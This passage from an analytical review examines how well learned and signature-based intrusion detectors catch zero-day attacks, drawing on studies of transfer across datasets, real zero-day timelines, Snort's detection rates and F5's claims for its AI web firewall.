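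El Mahdaouy and colleagues cite a gain of more than 9% in AUROC from the first approach on datasets such as UNSW-NB15, but they do not present it as a transfer result. They recommend testing such models across datasets. A useful comparison would pretrain one of two copies of a model, train both on the same labelled source and test both on a network absent from all the training data. A high score from the pretrained copy alone would not establish that pretraining helps, as the test of ET-BERT without pretraining showed.

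Language models instead use knowledge learned from text. In a 2026 comparison by Mehavilla and colleagues, the best of three small language models reached an F1 of about 0.96 on CIC-IoT-2023, just below XGBoost's 0.97. The language models needed fewer training examples than other neural networks, but the study used only one dataset.

In 2024, Bui, Boffa and colleagues split their data by date, which put new attacks in the test set, and the language model BERT's accuracy fell from 98% to 79%. A much larger model did no better than BERT, and pretraining on security text added less than one percentage point. The training and test data came from the same network.

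To test transfer, Atif and Ali wrote each flow as a line of text giving every feature's name and value, then trained RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, to classify the flows. RoBERTa matched XGBoost on UNSW-NB15, with an F1 of 0.994. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, which it had not trained on, its F1 was 0.66, slightly below the 0.67 it would have got by flagging every flow. It caught 87% of attacks, the same as XGBoost, but flagged 78% of benign flows, compared with XGBoost's 27%. Although RoBERTa had not trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, Atif and Ali had used that dataset's labels to choose the features.

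Atif and Ali altered attack flows from UNSW-NB15 by moving their features halfway towards the average benign flow. In this test, RoBERTa's F1 was 0.94 and XGBoost's was 0.77, so resistance to altered attacks did not predict which model would transfer better.

These results come from one training run of a small, old model and don't show how the much stronger language models of 2026 would perform. Like Jev, those models may have trained on the public datasets, so a convincing test would need traffic recorded after their training ended. Speed is another obstacle, since RoBERTa processed at most a few hundred flows per second, about 5,800 times fewer than XGBoost, and larger models would usually be slower.

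## Real zero-day attacks and detectors in use

Researchers staged almost all the attacks in the tests described so far, usually with public tools and against known vulnerabilities. Whether holding one of these attacks out of training is a fair substitute for a zero-day attack depends on what real zero-day attacks look like.

### What is new in a zero-day attack

Jibunoh and colleagues compared three collections of written records about real zero-day attacks.

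| Collection | Years covered | Records |
|---|---|---|
| The team's own selection | Four recent years | 42 |
| Google's Project Zero | 2014–2025 | 380 |
| ZERO-DAY.cz, run by a security company | 2006–2025 | 892 |

The two catalogues share 354 records. The team also examined the 42 incidents they had selected themselves and concluded that the vulnerability was new in each attack, but what the attackers did with it was mostly familiar. The vulnerabilities also tend to be of an old kind. Memory corruption, in which an attacker makes a program overwrite parts of its memory, accounts for 268 of Project Zero's 380 records (71%).

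Part of this finding, that the attacks involved unknown vulnerabilities, is true by definition because both catalogues list only vulnerabilities that attackers exploited before disclosure. The claim that the attackers' behaviour was familiar is more informative, but it is based on written descriptions of the 42 incidents, and the team had no network traffic to examine.

If they are right, a typical intrusion might look like this invented one:

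| Step | What an observer on the network could record |
|---|---|
| The attacker sends a crafted request to a web server | One request of ordinary size |
| The server downloads the attacker's program | A connection from the server to an unfamiliar machine |
| The attacker looks for other machines to break into | Many short connections inside the network |
| The program contacts its controller | Small messages at regular intervals |
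| The attacker copies files out | A large outgoing transfer |

Only the first step of the attack uses the new vulnerability, and its flow record may look like that of any other request. An anomaly detector could therefore miss this step. Jibunoh and colleagues argue that many real exploits, including ones that bypass a login or abuse a program's business logic, look statistically normal.

A detector of familiar behaviour may catch the later steps. For example, a supervised detector trained on port scans might catch the third step without having been trained on the exploit. It would raise the alarm only after the break-in, but that could still be early enough to save the files. Whether this works depends largely on which steps the attacker needs. In Roy and Minu's tests, models using only flow behaviour caught nearly all scans and none of the beacons.

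Held-out attack tests are therefore harder than real detection in one way and easier in another. Removing every port scan from the training data makes the test harder, because real defenders have plenty of port scans to train on. But the held-out attacks are often floods or scans that produce thousands of flows, which makes them easier to detect than a new exploit that may produce only one.

Jibunoh and colleagues want researchers to concentrate on finding vulnerabilities before attackers do. They point out that no learned detector was reported to have detected the Log4Shell flaw in the eight years before it became public. This criticism seems unfair, because the detectors inspect traffic and have nothing to find until someone exploits the flaw. The incident study is better evidence that detectors of unusual behaviour shouldn't be called zero-day detectors than that they shouldn't be used.

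### Attacks that went unnoticed for months

Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, measured how long real zero-day attacks lasted before anyone disclosed the vulnerability. They worked at Symantec, an antivirus company that had kept a history of the program files its customers downloaded. It covered 11 million computers and about 300 million files, from February 2008 to March 2012. Their method had four main steps:

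1. List the known vulnerabilities in Windows and Windows software, with the date on which each became public.
2. Find the malicious files that Symantec's antivirus signatures had since linked to each vulnerability.
3. Search the download history for the earliest appearance of any of those files.
4. If a file appeared before the disclosure date, count the vulnerability as a zero-day.

They found 18 zero-day vulnerabilities, 11 of which nobody had previously connected with a zero-day attack. The attacks lasted between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, with an average of 312 days and a median of about eight months. The dates they publish for the 18 attacks give a higher average, about 360 days. After disclosure, the number of attacks grew by a factor of 2 to 100,000.

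Fourteen of the 18 attacks reached 32 or fewer of the 11 million computers, and four reached only one. The Stuxnet worm and other malware that exploited the same vulnerability reached 1.5 million. A benchmark with thousands of examples of each attack resembles the few large outbreaks much more than the typical attack.

The durations are probably underestimates, because the download history began in 2008 and some attacks may have started earlier. The method also missed 24 zero-days that Symantec's analysts had reported. Many of them used malware that changes its file with every copy, and others were attacks on websites, which left no program file to search for. No such method can find attacks that are still undiscovered. Vulnerabilities can stay unknown for longer than the attacks. *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017), an article on research by the RAND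 Corporation, reports that vulnerabilities can go undetected for years.

These long delays are a problem for anomaly detectors. A company that trains one on a month of its own traffic could include an attack that nobody discovers until the following year. A single exploit among millions of requests would probably change the model very little, but the model could learn to classify months of regular beaconing as normal.

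### What old signatures catch

The usual argument for learned detectors is that signatures cannot catch zero-day attacks. Holm (2014) tested this in *Signature Based Intrusion Detection for Zero-Day Attacks* using Snort, the signature system that Sommer and Paxson found operators relying on. He loaded Snort with an old official rule set and ran 356 severe attacks against it. The rules were older than 183 of the attacks, so these were new to Snort, though not zero-day attacks in the strict sense.

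| Attacks | Number | Average detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Newer than the rules | 183 | 17% |
| Older than the rules | 173 | 54% |

Snort could catch some of the newer attacks because some of its rules match features that different exploits can share. A rule may match a request for a sensitive file, or the long run of do-nothing instructions that often precedes an attacker's code in memory. An exploit written years later may still contain either. This fits the incident study, since a new vulnerability often leads to a familiar kind of attack.

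Holm also checked how prone the successful rules were to false alarms and how easily an attacker could evade them. Taking both into account, he conservatively estimated the detection rate for new attacks at 8.2%, or about 15 of the 183.

A learned detector should at least beat these figures, but few studies make the comparison. The detection rates in the section on held-out attack types are mostly far above 17%, but they count flows from staged attacks, whereas Holm counted attacks, so one flood can add thousands of detections to those rates. A fair comparison would freeze a learned detector and a set of rules on the same date, test both on exploits published afterwards, and allow both the same number of false alarms on ordinary traffic.

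An exploit's publication date is an imperfect guide to whether an attack is new. Bilge and Dumitras found a public release date for an exploit in only four of their 18 cases. Each date was within a day of the vulnerability's disclosure, but by then attackers had been using working exploits for at least eight months. Traffic recorded before an exploit's publication date may therefore already contain it.

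### Learned detectors on real web traffic

A web application firewall inspects requests to a website and blocks those it classifies as malicious. Most such firewalls rely on signatures. In *ZeroWall*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2020) describe a learned detector of the same name that runs behind such a firewall and examines only the requests the firewall lets through.

The detector reads the text of each request and flags those it reproduces badly, much as the autoencoder from Hindy and colleagues does with flows. It uses a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one piece at a time. The network trains on past requests that the firewall allowed, on the assumption that nearly all were benign.

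Tang and colleagues tested it on eight recordings of real web traffic, with 1.4 billion requests in total. It found attacks that the existing firewalls had missed, and its F1 was above 0.98, which means that precision and detection rate were both at least 96%. If the test kept the natural mix of attacks and ordinary requests, this is much more impressive than the same score on a laboratory dataset, because the precision already reflects how rare attacks are.

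The design also measures how much a learned detector adds to the signatures a company already has, a practical question that most studies neglect. But "zero-day" here means an attack that one firewall's rules failed to match. That could include a modified version of an old attack, or one that better rules would have caught.

The score also depends on how accurately the requests were labelled. Suppose the traffic contained 1,000 attacks and the labellers recognised 800 of them. If ZeroWall caught 790 of those 800 and none of the other 200, its measured detection rate would be 99%, even though it caught only 79% of all the attacks.

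### A test of commercial products

Bridges, Oesch and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the Hype*, used a set of files instead of real traffic, which made the labels somewhat more certain. They tested four commercial malware detectors on 3,536 files, 2,554 of them malicious. Hundreds of the malicious files were meant to be new to the detectors. Some of the detectors used machine learning, and one relied on signatures.

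All four products had near-perfect precision, but 37% of the malware went undetected. The machine-learning detectors did better than the signature product on new malware and on program files, but Bridges and colleagues thought the signature product might be the better choice overall. The two products that inspected network traffic did poorly on files that did not arrive by web or email.

The detectors' precision would probably be lower in use, since 72% of the test files were malicious and hardly any files on an ordinary network are. The test also included only 982 benign files. Even a detector that flagged none of them could have a false-positive rate of 0.3%, which would mean about 3,000 false alarms a day in an organisation that handles a million files daily.

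The low detection rate is harder to dismiss. The test contained plenty of malware, and finished products that companies were paying for missed more than a third of it. However, the researchers deliberately included unusual types, so the files do not represent all malware.

### False alarms at work

Sommer and Paxson objected to learned detectors largely because of the burden of false alarms, but signature systems also have high rates of them. Tjhai and colleagues found in 2008 that 96% of Snort's alarms on a university's web server were false. Sommestad and Franke reported in 2015 that more than 98% of alarms in a cyber security exercise were false.

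If 96% of alarms are false, an analyst checks 24 false alarms for every real one. At ten minutes each, that takes four hours per attack. At 98%, it takes about eight hours. Analysts do tolerate this to some extent, since organisations kept using Snort. A learned detector that raises false alarms is useful only if the additional attacks it finds justify the extra work.

The burden of a false alarm also depends on how quickly an analyst can dismiss it. A signature-based alert includes the name of the matched attack, while an anomaly detector may provide only a score and a list of unusual values.

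Web firewalls differ in that they can block requests automatically. A false alarm can therefore stop a customer from paying or logging in, possibly without an analyst ever reviewing it. F5 (2026), which sells these firewalls, says false alarms are why most of them only monitor traffic.

### F5's 15 zero-days

In September 2026, the technology writer Tom Smith published an article headlined *F5's AI WAF Caught 15 Zero-Days Before a Human Ever Saw Them*, for which he interviewed Jimmy White, who is in charge of AI security technology at F5 (Smith, 2026). F5's press release about the AI firewall, issued two days earlier, gives no number of zero-days. An F5 vice-president had given different figures in Seoul in June, according to Digital Today (2026).

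| Account | Zero-days caught | False positives before | False positives after | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vice-president, June | 10 | 28% | Under 1% | 98%, up from 64% |
| Press release, 1 September | Not given | Not given | 1% | 98%, in internal testing |
| Smith's interview, 3 September | 15 | About 18% | About 1% | Not given |

The rise from 10 to 15 could reflect three more months of use. The change in the old false-positive figure from 28% to 18% is harder to explain, unless F5 ran a new test or changed the comparison.

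It is unclear from the three accounts whether the 1% is the share of legitimate requests that the firewall blocks or the share of blocked requests that were legitimate. Under the first reading, a site that receives ten million legitimate requests a day would block 100,000 of them, while the second would make the firewall excellent. The second reading, or a deliberately difficult test set, seems more likely, because a firewall that blocked 18% or 28% of all legitimate requests would have been unusable.

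F5 also leaves out most of what an outsider would need to check the figure of 15. It doesn't list the vulnerabilities or give the dates when the firewall first blocked each exploit and when each vulnerability became public. It also doesn't say how many zero-day attacks got through. Blocking 15 out of 20 attacks would be a very good result, but 15 out of 500 would be a lower detection rate than Snort's old rules achieved in Holm's test.

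F5 (2026) has published details of one test, on a vulnerability in LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to many AI models and stores their access keys. The vulnerability let an attacker insert database commands into the part of a request that normally carries a password or key. F5 attacked its own copy of LiteLLM twice. With only the default signatures switched on, the firewall let the attack through, and the attack script extracted a key from the database. With the AI features on, the firewall blocked the attack.

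This was not a zero-day attack, because LiteLLM's developers had released a corrected version on 19 April 2026 and F5 published its test on 30 July. F5 does not report testing any harmless requests, so its results don't show whether the AI setting blocks more attacks only because it blocks more requests of every kind. Testing the setting on harmless versions of the exploit, like those Kisielewicz and colleagues made, would be a suitable check.

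The test does fit the incident study well. The flaw in LiteLLM was new, but it allowed SQL injection, one of the oldest attacks on the web, so a model trained on past examples had a reasonable chance of recognising it. F5 explains that the neural network is a second check, which examines a suspicious fragment after a signature has picked it out. If so, an attack that no signature flags would never reach the network. Smith describes a more ambitious system that recognises novel attacks and then blocks anything similar. If that system wrongly classified a harmless request as an attack, it would block similar harmless requests too.

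Outside testing offers somewhat better evidence. Smith reports that the firewall scored 100% in tests by SecureIQLab, an independent laboratory, against two widely used lists of common web security risks. F5 says the laboratory's latest product comparison included legitimate traffic throughout, to measure false alarms. But the lists cover known kinds of attack. Even if the firewall had not encountered the test attacks before, as White told Smith, they were only new examples of familiar types.

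Other companies make similar claims. Cloudflare, whose network delivers and protects a great many websites, trained a model on confirmed attacks from its own traffic. It says the model lets customers block new techniques before they are publicly known. Cloudflare's scale makes it well placed to check this, but it doesn't support the claim with a count of such attacks or a false-positive rate.

### Less time between disclosure and attack

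Google counted fewer exploited zero-days in 2025 than in 2023, but attackers now move much faster once a vulnerability is public. F5's *The patch window has closed* cites figures from the Zero Day Clock, based on 3,515 pairs of vulnerabilities and exploits. The median time from disclosure to the first observed exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to six days in 2023 and four hours in 2024. If the years refer to disclosure, the later figures are too low, because the data cannot yet include a vulnerability disclosed in 2024 and first exploited in 2027. Even so, the first recorded attempt to exploit the LiteLLM flaw came within 36 hours of its entry in a global database. AI systems are also finding vulnerabilities far faster than people did. Jibunoh and colleagues report that Anthropic's model Mythos found thousands of unknown ones, including a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD.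 Defenders can fix the flaws they find this way, but attackers can use similar models. Detectors may therefore be most useful in the hours after disclosure, when the vulnerability is known but few organisations have installed a patch or a signature.

### Counting missed attacks

A company can count its detector's alarms, but it rarely learns which attacks the detector missed. One way to find out is to use Bilge and Dumitras's retrospective approach. The company would store its traffic, wait for new vulnerabilities to become public, search the stored traffic for earlier attempts to exploit them, and check whether the detector raised an alarm at the time.

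This requires a lot of storage and a long wait. Of the 18 attacks that Bilge and Dumitras dated, 16 began more than 90 days before disclosure, so a company that deleted its recordings after three months would have lost the start of those 16. Encryption can hide the exploit even in a complete recording. The attacks that are eventually discovered may also be clumsier and easier to detect than those that are not, so the measured detection rate could still be too high.

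False alarm counts are uncertain for a related reason. If a detector had flagged an attack on LiteLLM before the flaw became public, an analyst might have found nothing wrong with the request and recorded a false alarm. A detector that caught zero-day attacks would therefore look worse than it was until someone corrected the records.

Other researchers can seldom check such results because the traffic is private. They can't run a rival detector on F5's customer traffic or look for attacks that the company missed. But a company could publish some evidence without releasing any traffic. It could give an outside laboratory a dated, sealed record of every alarm it believes is a zero-day attack, then open the record once the vulnerabilities are public. The laboratory could count how many alarms came before disclosure, how many never matched a real vulnerability, and how many of the year's known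 zero-days were missing from the record.
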